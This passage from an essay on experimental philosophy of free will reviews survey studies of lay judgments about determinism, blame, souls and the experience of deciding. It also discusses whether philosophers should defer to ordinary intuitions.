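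In another study, Cova and Martinez found that participants who thought Jeremy could have acted differently with the same past were much more likely to say that people in Universe A have free will (a correlation of 0.65 for those who read about the robbery), but slightly less likely to blame him (−0.21). This suggests that participants were thinking about open possibilities when they judged free will but not when they judged blame. However, the statements about free will were about people in general, whereas the question about blame was about Jeremy. Part of the difference may arise because people are known to answer abstract and concrete questions differently.

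The survey in 20 countries raises a further difficulty, because participants gave Bill low ratings for control but still tended to blame him. The question about control didn't use the phrase "free will", so the phrase can't explain this gap. Perhaps participants took "control" to mean control over everything that led to the murder, including Bill's own character. But if they meant the control that matters for blame, they blamed him for something they thought he didn't sufficiently control, and we couldn't infer their views about control from their blame.

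The motivated account doesn't explain these gaps well either. If people adjust their view of free will to justify blame, those who blamed Bill should have said he had free will. A substantial number didn't, so either they don't think blame requires free will or they weren't trying to make their answers consistent.

Researchers could find out by asking these participants a follow-up question that Cova and Martinez didn't ask: "You said that Bill deserves blame but that he didn't have free will. Is his lack of free will a reason to blame him less?" People with two separate concepts should say no. People who were misled by the phrase should explain that Bill had all the control he needed. Some might withdraw the blame, which would suggest that they accept the philosophers' definition but hadn't applied it.

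### What blame can establish

Judgments of blame are good evidence of what people accept as an excuse. Most people excuse a man whose body someone else controls, but they often don't excuse a man merely because he would have done the same thing anyway. Asking people about "free will" could not have shown this as clearly, because the phrase also brings to mind pressure and whether the future is open.

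It is less clear that judgments of blame can show whether people are compatibilists about responsibility, because people also judge responsibility in general. In the study where 67% held Bill responsible, only 28% of those who answered the general question agreed that people in Universe A can be responsible. P. F. Strawson's approach gives us some reason to trust the answers about Bill, since we resent particular people and not humanity as a whole. But general principles are also part of our practice of blaming people. Parents teach children that it is unfair to blame someone for what they couldn't help, and adults appeal to the same principle when they defend a friend. Someone who applies this principle to everybody in Universe A is also using the ordinary idea of responsibility.

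Blame also has weaker and stronger senses, which survey questions seldom distinguish. Participants who say that Bill deserves blame may mean that he is the culprit, that society should punish him to deter others, or that he deserves to suffer even if it helps nobody. Galen Strawson's argument is about the last kind of responsibility, so someone who blames Bill to deter other murderers hasn't disagreed with Strawson.

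Judgments of blame also do not show that anyone deserves blame. When villagers blamed a failed harvest on a neighbour's witchcraft, their accusations were evidence of what they believed about witches, not evidence that the neighbour was one. Similarly, we can learn something about most people's standards from their willingness to blame Bill, but not whether he meets the standards that just punishment requires.

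Harris could be right that many people think "free will" requires an open future, but wrong that they think responsibility depends on free will. Those who blame Bill while denying that he has free will don't seem to think it does, so persuading them that free will is an illusion might not change whom they blame.

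## Studying the concept without describing a deterministic world

Even when researchers ask only whether Bill deserves blame, they first have to describe a deterministic universe, and many participants misread the description. Other researchers avoid this problem by saying little or nothing about determinism. They ask people what "free will" means, give them general statements to rate, show them films of moving objects, or ask what it feels like to make a decision.

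### Asking people what free will is

Monroe and Malle (2009), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked students at the University of Oregon to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 students who gave usable answers, 65% mentioned making a decision or choice, 33% mentioned doing what you want, and 29% mentioned acting without internal or external constraints. Only one answer came close to describing an uncaused cause. That student wrote of a decision "completely untouched by outside factors", but may just have meant freedom from pressure.

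Monroe and Malle pooled the students' answers and concluded that people understand free will as a choice that fulfils one's desires and is free from constraints. Most students mentioned only one of these three elements, and very few mentioned all three. Monroe and Malle assume that everyone has the same concept and describes part of it, but a student who wrote about doing what you want may not have had the same thing in mind as one who wrote about resisting peer pressure. *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being*, by other researchers, reports answers to the same question. About as many participants mentioned choice (64%) as in Monroe and Malle's study, but far more mentioned a lack of constraint (69%), and none mentioned indeterminism.

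The three elements are consistent with one another, and Ruth's order at lunch satisfies all of them. If they make up the whole concept, it is coherent and applies to us. But "choice" could mean more than it seems to. Monroe and Malle's sample answers about choice include one about having the option "to take one or more paths", which a libertarian might also have written.

To find out whether the students held unstated assumptions about causes, Monroe and Malle then told them that neuroscientists consider free will a "false impression" because neural impulses cause all our behaviour. Of 175 students, 49% rejected this claim, 26% accepted it and 25% wavered. Among the 94 who gave a counterargument, the most common one (55%) was that people do make choices. Most of these students didn't explain how choice works. Ten said that people can go against their neural impulses, as though a person were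 something other than their brain.

Monroe and Malle tentatively classify about two thirds of the students as compatibilists. This group includes the 46 who accepted the neuroscientists' claim, which is strange, because those students had agreed that free will is an illusion if neural impulses cause everything we do. If we count them as incompatibilists instead, the share of compatibilists falls to about one third.

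Interviews could help, because an interviewer can ask what someone means by "choice". Some critics of natural compatibilism have held short interviews alongside the usual surveys, and reworded a survey as a result. Monroe and Malle acknowledge that longer interviews might have produced different answers from their questionnaire.

### Agreeing with general statements

Psychologists have used questionnaires about free will for decades, but many were poorly suited to finding out what people mean by the term. One from 1982 presented free will and determinism as opposites, so a compatibilist had no way to answer. In the most common questionnaire today, the free will section includes statements about responsibility, such as "Criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do". *Distinguishing free will from moral responsibility when measuring free will beliefs* (Stinnett, Rodriguez and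 colleagues, 2024) therefore divides that section into separate measures of free will and responsibility.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2014) developed a two-part questionnaire in *The free will inventory*. The first part measures how strongly people believe in free will, in determinism and in a mind that is more than the brain. The researchers point out that how strongly people believe in free will tells us little about what they think it is. Dennett and van Inwagen, for example, both firmly believe that people have free will but disagree about what it is.

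Scores for belief in free will and belief in determinism were uncorrelated, which *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* describes as a common result. Some psychologists infer that people see the two as compatible. But participants may never have considered the two beliefs together, and the correlation reflects only their beliefs about our world.

The second part of the inventory is more useful because it includes statements about what free will and responsibility require, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

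| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Free will is the ability to choose differently even if everything beforehand were exactly the same | 5.44 |
| Free will is the ability to choose on the basis of one's beliefs and desires, so that different ones would have led to a different choice | 5.45 |
| Nobody could perfectly predict the decisions of someone with free will | 5.31 |
| People could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern behaviour | 5.39 |
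| To be responsible for what we do now, we must be responsible for all the earlier decisions and actions that led to it | 5.35 |

The first two statements describe the unconditional and conditional abilities to do otherwise, and people agreed with them equally. For *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019) gave the inventory to 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. They call it paradoxical that 86% of the Americans who accepted a compatibilist definition also accepted an incompatibilist one. But 77% of all the Americans accepted the first statement in the table, so the overlap would have been large even if the answers had been unrelated.

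Participants who accepted both statements didn't necessarily contradict themselves either, since Ruth could have both abilities. The statements conflict only if each is a complete definition of free will, but participants may have read them as two things that are true of it. The same problem affects the questionnaire by Deery, Davis and Carey, on which people also agreed with both sides.

The last statement in the table resembles the second step of Galen Strawson's argument, and 78% of participants accepted it. Their agreement would be good evidence that the ordinary concept is impossible to satisfy if the statement required people to create themselves, but it mentions only earlier decisions and actions, not the character or values behind them. A person's first decision has no earlier decisions behind it, so the series ends there and a person can meet the requirement. Strawson gets an infinite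 regress only if people also accept that they must be responsible for the values they started with.

### Whether free will needs a soul

If people thought that only an immaterial soul could have free will, scientists might show that free will doesn't exist without settling anything about determinism. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Alfred Mele describes a study in which he, Andrew Vonasch and Roy Baumeister asked participants to imagine that scientists had discovered that nobody has a soul. In the imagined scenario, a man named John sees a stranger drop a twenty-dollar bill and keeps it. In another version, John picks the stranger's pocket. Mele also reports an earlier survey by Nahmias. Both the inventory and the survey by Wisniewski and colleagues include a statement about souls.

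| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does John, who has no soul, have free will when he keeps the money? | 90% agreed, 4% disagreed |
| Does he have it when he picks the pocket? | 87% agreed, 10% disagreed |
| Do humans have free will only because they have nonphysical souls? (Nahmias) | 15% to 25% agreed |
| Would people lack free will if they turned out to lack souls? (the inventory) | Average of 3.8 out of 7 |
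| The same statement (Wisniewski and colleagues) | 77% of Americans and 83% of Singaporeans agreed |

It is hard to see how the last two rows could both be right about Americans. If 77% of the Americans who first answered the inventory had agreed, their average would have been at least

0.77 × 5 + 0.23 × 1 = 4.08,

even if all those who agreed had chosen the weakest form of agreement (5) and everyone else had strongly disagreed (1). Another result from the later survey is also surprising. Only about 26% of its American participants accepted that people have free will as long as nobody coerces or constrains them, although participants in the original study tended to accept this (an average of 4.8). A mix-up between statements in the later analysis would explain both differences, but only the raw data could confirm that.

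People who believe in a nonphysical mind tend to believe more strongly in free will. Wisniewski and colleagues found this in both countries, and *A free will needs a free mind* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2018) also reports a connection. But the correlation doesn't show that a soul is part of what people mean by free will, because religious people may be more likely to believe in both. People can also score highly on the inventory's measure of belief in a nonphysical mind by agreeing that the mind can't simply be reduced to the brain, which many people who don't believe in souls would accept.

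The stories about John are better evidence, because participants had to judge someone without a soul. Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, propose that people care about unconstrained conscious choice. In their five experiments with 1,596 people, the lack of a soul lowered judgments of free will, but apparently only because it made some participants doubt that the person could make conscious decisions. In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics* describes a similar experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, in which people judged human and robot wrongdoers that differed in whether they could make choices and whether they had a soul. The ability to choose affected people's judgments more than having a soul did.

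We learn little about determinism from any of this. Van Inwagen's consequence argument has no premise about souls, and a person without one could still live in an undetermined universe. People who call John free may be compatibilists, or they may assume that his brain left him able to return the money.

"Lack of constraint" is also ambiguous. Ordinary influences don't seem to count as constraints. In the study of Sapolsky's definition, for example, 87% of participants said that people who booked a trip to Hawaii after seeing an advertisement had free will, though the advertisement made booking only slightly more likely. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether being fully determined counts as a constraint. *Freedom From What?* found that people who denied that someone in a determined scenario was free were thinking about freedom from determination. When they later considered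 scenarios without determinism, they seemed to think about freedom from constraint instead.

### Seeing free will in a moving marble

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Most viewers described the shapes as having wants and intentions. In *Beyond the Courtroom*, Machery, Kneer and colleagues think that people often see free will in a similar way, without reasoning about it. They complain that philosophers study free will as though everyone were a judge in a courtroom.

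In one study, 782 people each watched one of four short films in which a mouse tries to open a door to reach some cheese. A marble either opens the door or blocks it. In half the films, the marble rolls as an ordinary marble would. In the others, it starts and stops by itself, changes direction and responds to the mouse. Participants rated whether the marble seemed to act of its own free will and to control its movements. They gave much higher ratings when it moved by itself.

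Machery and colleagues also asked participants whether the marble seemed to obey the laws of physical movement, and whether its path seemed to be determined by how it entered the room and by the room's shape. Once they controlled for the beliefs and desires participants attributed to the marble, these answers didn't help explain the ratings of free will. They conclude that determinism doesn't influence how we experience free will.

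That conclusion is too strong, because the questions were about whether the marble rolled like a billiard ball. A real mouse doesn't move like a billiard ball, yet the past and the laws of nature might still determine everything it does. Participants also said only how the marble *seemed*, and they may not have believed it was that way, just as someone can say that the sun seems to move across the sky without believing that it does.

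The films may show what prompts people to think of free will, but that may not be what they think free will is. People often recognise a doctor by a white coat, but they know that a coat doesn't make anyone a doctor. If the participants had learned that a magnet under the floor was moving the marble, they would probably have withdrawn their judgment that it was free. Researchers would learn more about the concept from an experiment that revealed different hidden causes than from first impressions.

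The films provide some evidence against the idea that people see free will mainly because they want to blame. Participants attributed more free will to the self-moving marble when it helped the mouse than when it got in the way. But Machery and colleagues mention a possible simpler explanation. The helpful marble was in a position to see the mouse struggling with the door and the other was not, so viewers could more easily suppose that the helpful one knew what it was doing.

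### What deciding feels like

The ordinary concept of free will may come from our experience of making decisions. Philosophers who describe this experience disagree about it. The libertarian Timothy O'Connor says that he seems to be the source of his decisions in a way "not prefigured by what has gone before". Adolf Grünbaum thought that when we feel we could have acted otherwise, we feel only that we could have done so if a different motive had prevailed. In *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026) suspect that philosophers' theories influence what they notice in themselves, or even what they experience, which is a good reason to ask other people.

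Honma and colleagues review two such attempts, which produced opposite results. In 2004, Nahmias and three colleagues asked 96 students to recall a tough decision they had made and explain what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". About two thirds said they meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires, while about one third meant that they could have done so with everything exactly the same.

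In 2013, Deery, Bedke and Nichols asked people about a decision while they were making it. Participants chose which of two charities should receive a donation, and some of them knew the money was real. Those who said it felt as though they could choose either charity then learned what determinism is and took a short test on it. They then rated how much they agreed that, if determinism was true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7 for real donations and 5.6 for imaginary ones.

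Deery and colleagues also tested whether people were feeling only uncertainty. Participants chose between two buttons, one of which earned a small bonus. They tended to say that determinism would conflict with their feeling of being able to press either button (5.3), but not with their feeling of not knowing which button earned the bonus (2.7). Honma and colleagues object that the second question was about the wrong kind of uncertainty, because before deciding, people are uncertain about what they will choose as well as about which option is better.

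The 2013 study is better in that participants didn't have to remember an old decision. But the researchers had to explain determinism before asking the important question, which reintroduced the problem this kind of study might have avoided. The explanation may also have changed how participants interpreted an earlier feeling. To answer the final question, participants had to work out what follows from determinism, which is a judgment about their experience rather than part of it.

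Terence Horgan, as Honma and colleagues report, also points out that people who don't experience their choices as determined may wrongly infer that they experience them as undetermined. When Ruth decides on soup, she isn't aware of any cause reaching back to 1900. She isn't aware of her liver either, but that doesn't mean she experiences herself as having no liver.

These studies also concern deliberate decisions, and philosophers disagree about whether free will is limited to such cases. Van Inwagen thinks we exercise it only in real struggles, such as between duty and desire, or between values we can't compare. Ordinary speakers don't seem to agree. Mele cites a 2017 study by Robert Deutschländer, Michael Pauen and John-Dylan Haynes, who asked people to rate how free an action was from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.0 when a man thought carefully about two very different job offers before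 accepting one, and 5.5 when a man accepted one of two identical offers without thinking.

This matters for the charge of incoherence, which depends on the requirement that people's earlier character settle what they choose. Nothing about the second man seems to explain why he took one job rather than the other, yet people still thought his action was free. They may have assumed some hidden cause, and they weren't asked whether he deserved credit for his choice. Even so, the result doesn't support that requirement.

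### Other languages

Most of these studies were in English, and English speakers may associate "free will" with ideas that other people don't. Cova points out that some languages have no such phrase. Wisniewski and colleagues found that belief in free will was about equally common in the United States (82%) and Singapore (85%), although far more people in Singapore believed in determinism (59%, compared with 31%). This is a useful comparison between countries, but everyone answered in English, so it doesn't show whether people would answer the same way in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil.

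Translating the questionnaire only partly solves the problem, because the translator has to choose an equivalent for "free will" before anyone can test whether the two phrases match. It would be better to start with the words people already use for acting willingly, having a choice or being forced, and see which acts people use them for. If speakers of a language without the phrase excused the same people as English speakers but saw no conflict with determinism, the conflict might come from the English phrase. If they saw the same conflict, the phrase would be a less likely explanation.

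### Whether silence about determinism is itself a finding

The main objection to these methods is that people who never mention determinism haven't told us whether free will is compatible with it. People leave what they take for granted out of their definitions. Someone who defines a swimming pool as a place to swim probably won't add that the water mustn't be frozen. Monroe and Malle accept that their students may have had unstated assumptions about indeterminism.

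Monroe and Malle reply that the students could have expressed such assumptions both when they defined free will and when they defended it against the neuroscientists. The students didn't offer much of a theory about how choices come about on either occasion. Monroe and Malle therefore think that the ordinary concept specifies what a choice does, such as turning beliefs and desires into an intention, but not what kind of physical process carries it out. Similarly, people can understand what a clock is without having any view about whether clocks need springs.

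If they are right, the concept isn't contradictory, because it requires neither determinism nor indeterminism. May's proposal that the concept leaves some cases undecided would also fit. People might accept both the conditional and the unconditional definitions in the inventory because each is a reasonable way to settle a question they had left open.

But a concept can have consequences that nobody mentions when defining it. Most people who explain what a prime number is don't add that there are infinitely many, though this follows from the definition. Likewise, if van Inwagen's consequence argument is sound, the students' definition already rules out free will in a deterministic universe, although none of them said so. Their silence is good evidence that they don't have a theory about determinism, but to know whether their concept is neutral, we also have to know whether van Inwagen's premises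 are true of what they call a choice.

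## Whether philosophers should answer to lay judgment

Even if researchers established exactly what most people mean by "free will", philosophers could still ask why that meaning should matter to them. Physicists don't ask the public what "mass" means before deciding what has mass, and van Inwagen's premises wouldn't become true because most people agreed with them.

### Why philosophers consult ordinary judgment

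Many philosophical problems grow out of everyday thought, as *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) points out, and free will is one of them. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson argues that philosophers who debate free action are asking about free action as people ordinarily conceive of it. A philosopher who defines a free action as one where the person would have done otherwise if they had chosen to changes the question to one with an easy answer, since free actions in that sense obviously exist and are obviously compatible with determinism. Jackson thinks we discover the ordinary conception by asking which possible cases strike people as free. Philosophers can often start with their own reactions, but Nahmias and colleagues quote him as recommending "serious opinion polls" when necessary.

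If Jackson is right, philosophers learn from ordinary judgment what the question is, but they don't have to keep the ordinary conception. Jackson says that his own untutored conception of free action conflicts with determinism, and he defends a slightly different one that is compatible with it.

Nahmias and colleagues add that a philosopher who ignores ordinary usage may be theorising about something nobody else means. Logicians can define validity as they like, but people care about free will because of its connection with blame, gratitude and punishment. If a philosopher proves that nobody has some property that only philosophers call "free will", a judge has no reason to sentence anyone differently. Compatibilists face the same risk. If people are worried about the unconditional ability to do otherwise, telling them that they have the conditional one won't reassure them. A philosopher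 may still study a technical notion, but must explain why anyone else should care about it.

Surveys can also test philosophers' claims about what most people think. This is their least controversial use, because such claims are factual. Laura Ekstrom wrote that we come to the debate, "nearly all of us, as pretheoretic incompatibilists". Jan Cover and John O'Leary-Hawthorne, drawing partly on discussions with their students, called it "at best poor anthropology" to say that compatibilism does full justice to the ordinary conception of freedom. Nahmias and colleagues reply that a compatibilist teacher can present the issue so that most students raise their hands for compatibilism. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, also warn that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. However, a survey showing that Ekstrom is wrong about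 the public would not show that she is wrong about free will.

### Who has the burden of proof

Nahmias and colleagues argue that if ordinary intuitions don't support incompatibilism, incompatibilists have the burden of proof. One reason is that incompatibilists claim that no possible world contains both free will and determinism, whereas compatibilists claim only that at least one does. They follow the philosopher William Lycan, who holds that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it unless the impossibility is obvious.

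The other reason is that incompatibilist theories require more to be true of the world. Nahmias and colleagues imagine two philosophers, Hal and Dave, who agree that an action is an event caused in the right way by beliefs and desires. Dave adds that the beliefs and desires must not be physical. He needs a special reason for this extra condition, because if he is right and our beliefs are physical, nobody has ever acted. Incompatibilists similarly add that determinism must be false. Nahmias and colleagues propose a version of Ockham's razor for such disputes, on which we should prefer the theory that requires less to be true, other things being equal.

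This rule is less helpful than it seems. The theory that knowledge is merely confident belief requires less of the world than the theory that the belief must also be true, but nobody would accept it, even provisionally. Nahmias and colleagues could reply that other things aren't equal here, since everyone agrees that nobody can know a falsehood. But then the rule adds little, because ordinary judgment decides the matter, and ordinary judgment about free will is mixed.

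Incompatibilists have also offered van Inwagen's consequence argument, but Nahmias and colleagues reply that its premises need support too. If people think Jeremy robbed the bank freely, they may not accept that having no choice about the past and the laws of nature means having no choice about what follows from them. Or they may accept this but think freedom requires a different kind of choice from the one in the argument.

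An incompatibilist might answer that intuitions about choice are more basic than intuitions about Jeremy and so should take priority. But people don't always reason from the more basic idea. In experiments by Knobe, an executive who doesn't care about the environment starts a profitable programme that he knows will harm it. Of the participants, 87% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 29% said he had the intention to harm it. Some philosophers accept the first judgment and give up the principle that doing something intentionally requires intending it. So even if people accept van Inwagen's premises, we can't assume that they should change their minds about Jeremy rather than about the premises.

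### Truth and opinion

The philosopher Tamler Sommers reports a common objection to the surveys, that philosophers want to know the truth about free will, not people's opinions about it. The objection doesn't apply when surveys are used to test claims like Ekstrom's, which are about opinions. Opinions are also sometimes evidence of the truth. Björnsson, in *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, considers whether a large majority of non-philosophers could tell us which side is right.

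Suppose that each person has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is correct, that people answer independently, and that we began by thinking both answers equally likely. If one answer leads by m votes, the odds that it is correct are

(p / (1 − p))^m to 1.

If each person has a 55% chance of being right (p = 0.55) and the vote is 61 to 39, the margin m is 22 and the odds that the majority is right are about 83 to 1. Even if each person is right only 50.5% of the time, a vote of 605 to 395 gives odds of about 67 to 1. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, while the slight tendency to be right always favours the same answer.

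The formula gives absurd results when applied to the free will surveys. In the four-country study, about 162 of the 231 students said that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible. If p is 0.55, the odds are about a hundred million to one that they are right. But more than 80% of the 262 people who read Cova and Martinez's longer description of determinism said that Jeremy deserved blame or praise, and the same formula gives even higher odds that they are right. The two majorities can hardly both be correct, so the formula's assumptions must fail for at least one of them.

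Björnsson doubts that people's answers are independent. Most of us have similar experiences of blaming and excusing others, and similar habits of thought, so a thousand answers may provide little more evidence than a few dozen. He also points out that we need to know why people make mistakes. Suppose 75% of people would give incompatibilist answers if incompatibilism were true, and 50% would if it were false, because something about determinism misleads them. If 58 people out of 100 then gave incompatibilist answers, this would be strong evidence for *compatibilism*, since 58 is much closer to 50 than to 75. Nobody knows the real percentages, because researchers disagree about which answers are mistakes.

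Björnsson applies the same reasoning to philosophers. Specialists have read the same few famous arguments, so their votes aren't independent either. If we ignored this and simply counted votes, the compatibilists' lead would make compatibilism almost certain.

### Surveys or conversations

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, agrees that philosophers should care about ordinary concepts, but denies that surveys can reveal them. When philosophers say "we would call Ruth's order free", he takes them to mean that people would call it free under these conditions:

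1. They are competent with the concept.
2. They consider the case in conditions that don't distort their judgment.
3. Only the meaning of the words influences their answer.

He calls judgments that meet these conditions robust intuitions, and other answers surface intuitions. This differs from Knobe's distinction between an intuition and a belief, since a robust intuition may take careful thought.

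Kauppinen borrows an example from Saul Kripke to show why actual answers aren't enough. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by "plus", and they would correct the mistake if someone pointed it out. A whole community could likewise misapply its own concept. This is more likely in unusual cases, such as Kauppinen's example of a universe that restarts over and over while someone commits the same crime each time.

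The third condition matters because people avoid saying things that are true but misleading. It would be true but odd to say that Ruth ordered her soup voluntarily, because this suggests that people usually order soup under duress. Cova gives a similar explanation for why participants hesitated to say that Bill killed for money "of his own free will".

Kauppinen thinks only dialogue can create the right conditions. The philosopher has to vary the examples, point out apparent inconsistencies and ask whether people stand by their answers. He also lets philosophers rely on their own reflection, because other speakers have been correcting their use of words all their lives.

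He supports this with a dilemma about disagreement. Most students in the Supercomputer study called Jeremy free, and the rest disagreed. If each answer reveals the student's concept, the two groups have different concepts and are talking about different things. If the answers don't reveal the students' concepts, there was no point in asking. But answers can also be fallible evidence of those concepts. A doctor can still learn something about a patient's temperature from a thermometer that is sometimes wrong, especially if she takes several readings and knows what disturbs it.

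Nadelhoffer and Nahmias reply that researchers can study dialogue experimentally by having the same structured conversation with hundreds of people and comparing the results. If informal conversations can reveal robust intuitions, controlled ones should be able to as well. Researchers have also tested some of the influences that worry Kauppinen. Alfred Mele suggested that people call the executive's harm intentional only because they assume that nobody deserves blame for unintentional harm. To test this, researchers first reminded participants that drunk drivers deserve blame for deaths they cause unintentionally. Participants agreed but still said that the executive had harmed the environment intentionally.

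Nadelhoffer and Nahmias were too optimistic about another safeguard. They expected individual mistakes to cancel out in a large sample unless many people made the same kind of mistake. Later studies of how people read deterministic stories suggested that many do. This supports Kauppinen's view that a simple comprehension question doesn't establish competence. However, survey researchers discovered the problem themselves and have made some progress in correcting it.

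Kauppinen acknowledges that in a dialogue the questioner may lead people towards a favoured answer. Galen Strawson persuaded nearly all his students that nobody is truly responsible, while a compatibilist teacher can apparently get a majority for the opposite view. Researchers could measure this influence by randomly assigning people to interviewers on different sides. Nahmias and Sommers planned to avoid interviewers by using an online survey in which people would rate the premises of an argument like Strawson's, then its conclusion, and then choose how to resolve any conflict between their ratings. Such a survey could also show which judgments people are willing to give up.

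### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), deny that philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence. On their view, philosophers who describe a case also give arguments for their verdict, and readers should assess those arguments. Kauppinen and many of the philosophers he criticises assume that philosophers do use intuitions as evidence.

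Harry Frankfurt's example, the model for the story of Martin and the chip in his brain, fits this description quite well. Frankfurt reported that the killer seems responsible, but he also gave an argument for it. He argued that because the device never has to intervene, it plays no part in explaining what the killer does and so gives him no excuse. If that argument is good, it would remain good even if most people denied that Martin acted freely.

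Experimentalists can reply that arguments need premises. One premise of Frankfurt's argument is that a circumstance can excuse an action only if it helps explain why the person acted. A philosopher can defend this premise with a further argument, but that argument will have premises too, and at some point the philosopher will probably say that one of them just seems right. Nahmias and colleagues similarly argue that if defenders of the consequence argument say its premises are intuitive to everyone, we can test whether they are.

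Cappelen and Deutsch are more convincing about how philosophers ought to argue than about how philosophers have argued over free will, since writers such as Kane and Ekstrom openly claimed the support of common sense. Their view also doesn't answer Jackson's point that, however good an argument about "choice" may be, we still need to know whether it is about what people ordinarily call a choice.

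### Whether philosophers are better judges

Some philosophers accept that intuitions are evidence but prefer their own to the public's. Timothy Williamson compares training in philosophy to training in law, since both teach students to apply general concepts carefully to particular cases. He thinks surveys of untrained people give us no more reason to distrust philosophers than beginners' mistakes about legal cases give us to distrust lawyers.

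Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues object that people become experts where they get plenty of clear feedback, as in chess, weather forecasting and judging livestock. A philosopher who calls Jeremy free never finds out whether that was correct. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about them. Jesper Ryberg adds that beginners at chess have only vague intuitions about a position, whereas beginners in ethics readily judge moral cases, so it is unclear what training in ethics contributes.

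*The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* answers Ryberg with evidence that most lay people misread determinism. People who make the bypassing or intrusion error are judging a different universe from the one in the story. Training helps philosophers picture the universe described, so their intuitions are at least about determinism. The paper concedes that nobody has directly tested whether philosophers understand determinism better, but argues that those who write about these misreadings must do so.

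That is probably true, but it favours people who understand determinism, not philosophers as such. The paper accepts that students who understand determinism after a few hours of teaching may judge about as reliably as professionals, just as a school pupil with good instructions can split water into hydrogen and oxygen as well as a chemist can. If so, the intuitions of the 94 participants who passed Cova and Martinez's checks, most of whom blamed or praised Jeremy, should count for about as much as those of 94 philosophers. Understanding determinism evidently doesn't settle whether it rules out free will, because philosophers who understand it still disagree.

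It is also hard to test whether someone understands determinism without taking sides on whether it rules out the ability to do otherwise. According to *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will*, determinism "conceptually excludes alternative possibilities", so anyone who thinks that people in a deterministic universe could have acted differently has misunderstood it. By that standard, David Lewis misunderstood determinism, because he thought that a determined person can be able to do otherwise. A fair test would check only whether people understand that a different action could not follow from exactly the same past and laws, which Lewis would have accepted.

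Nadelhoffer and Nahmias suspect that years of defending a position affect what seems obvious to a philosopher. If so, the philosopher's intuitions are partly a product of the theory and can't provide independent support for it. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also suggest that people who start with different intuitions may adopt different theories, and then dwell on the examples that support them. In that case, the intuitions are still evidence, but the philosopher may have neglected others that point the other way.

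The little evidence about training is inconclusive. Nahmias and colleagues gave the story of Fred, Barney and the lost wallets to an introductory class that had just spent two weeks on free will. In that class, 83% said the twins acted of their own free will, compared with 76% of students without the training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks of teaching therefore doesn't seem to turn students against compatibilism, but we can infer little from this about the effects of a career in philosophy. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias proposed testing students before and after courses taught by philosophers with opposing views. If both groups came to understand determinism equally well but moved towards their teachers' opinions, the training would be both improving their comprehension and instilling a theory.

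### Which claims depend on lay judgment

| Question | What lay judgment contributes |
|---|---|
| Do most people start out as incompatibilists? | It settles the question, if we can measure it accurately |
| What does "free will" ordinarily mean? | It is the main evidence, provided that people understand the cases |
| Which side has the burden of proof? | It counts for something, but so does how much each theory requires of the world |
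| Is determinism true? | Nothing |
| Is the consequence argument valid? | Nothing |

Logicians can check whether an argument is valid without asking anyone. When McKay and Johnson refuted van Inwagen's original rule with the example of a coin that nobody tosses, it didn't matter how many people had found the rule obvious.

But even if determinism is true and van Inwagen's repaired argument is sound, the argument shows only that Ruth has no choice, in his stricter sense, about the soup. Whether she ordered it freely also depends on whether people require that kind of choice to call an order free, and van Inwagen can't prove by logic that they do.

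## What follows if the ordinary concept is incoherent

Suppose further research found a real contradiction in the ordinary concept of free will. Most people accept that someone is in charge of what they do if they act on their own values, but also that they aren't in charge unless they had the final say about those values. They see that the two rules clash but won't give up either. The natural conclusion is that free will doesn't exist. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, while others think we could repair the concept, keep the word, or leave the mistaken belief alone.

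### Giving up free will

Eliminativists think that free will doesn't exist and that we should stop justifying blame and punishment by appeal to it. Their argument from incoherence is short:

1. "Free will" applies to something only if that thing satisfies the ordinary concept.
2. Nothing can satisfy contradictory requirements.
3. So nobody has free will.

Eliminativists would drop the term "free will", as chemists dropped "phlogiston" when they learned that burning wood and rusting metal don't release any such substance. Eliminativists could still support imprisoning dangerous criminals. Pereboom compares these criminals to people with a contagious disease, whom we may quarantine even though they have done nothing to deserve it. Eliminativists would object only to making people suffer on the grounds that they deserve it.

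The first premise is open to doubt. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the ordinary idea of a set, on which every condition picks out the set of things that meet it. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R,

which is impossible. Mathematicians didn't conclude that there are no sets. They restricted the conditions that pick out a set, and kept both the word and nearly all the mathematics they had done with it. So even if the concept of free will contains a contradiction, eliminativists still have to show that no repaired version could do the same work.

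McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, adds a moral objection to eliminativism. She thinks that eliminativists worry mainly about harming people who don't deserve it, that their opponents worry mainly about victims of wrongdoing, and that victims should come first. According to McCormick, if nobody holds an attacker responsible, we fail to defend the person attacked. But eliminativists can still condemn the attack, lock up the attacker and compensate the victim. They can't tell the victim that the attacker deserves to suffer, but a victim's need to hear this doesn't make it true.

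### Repairing the concept

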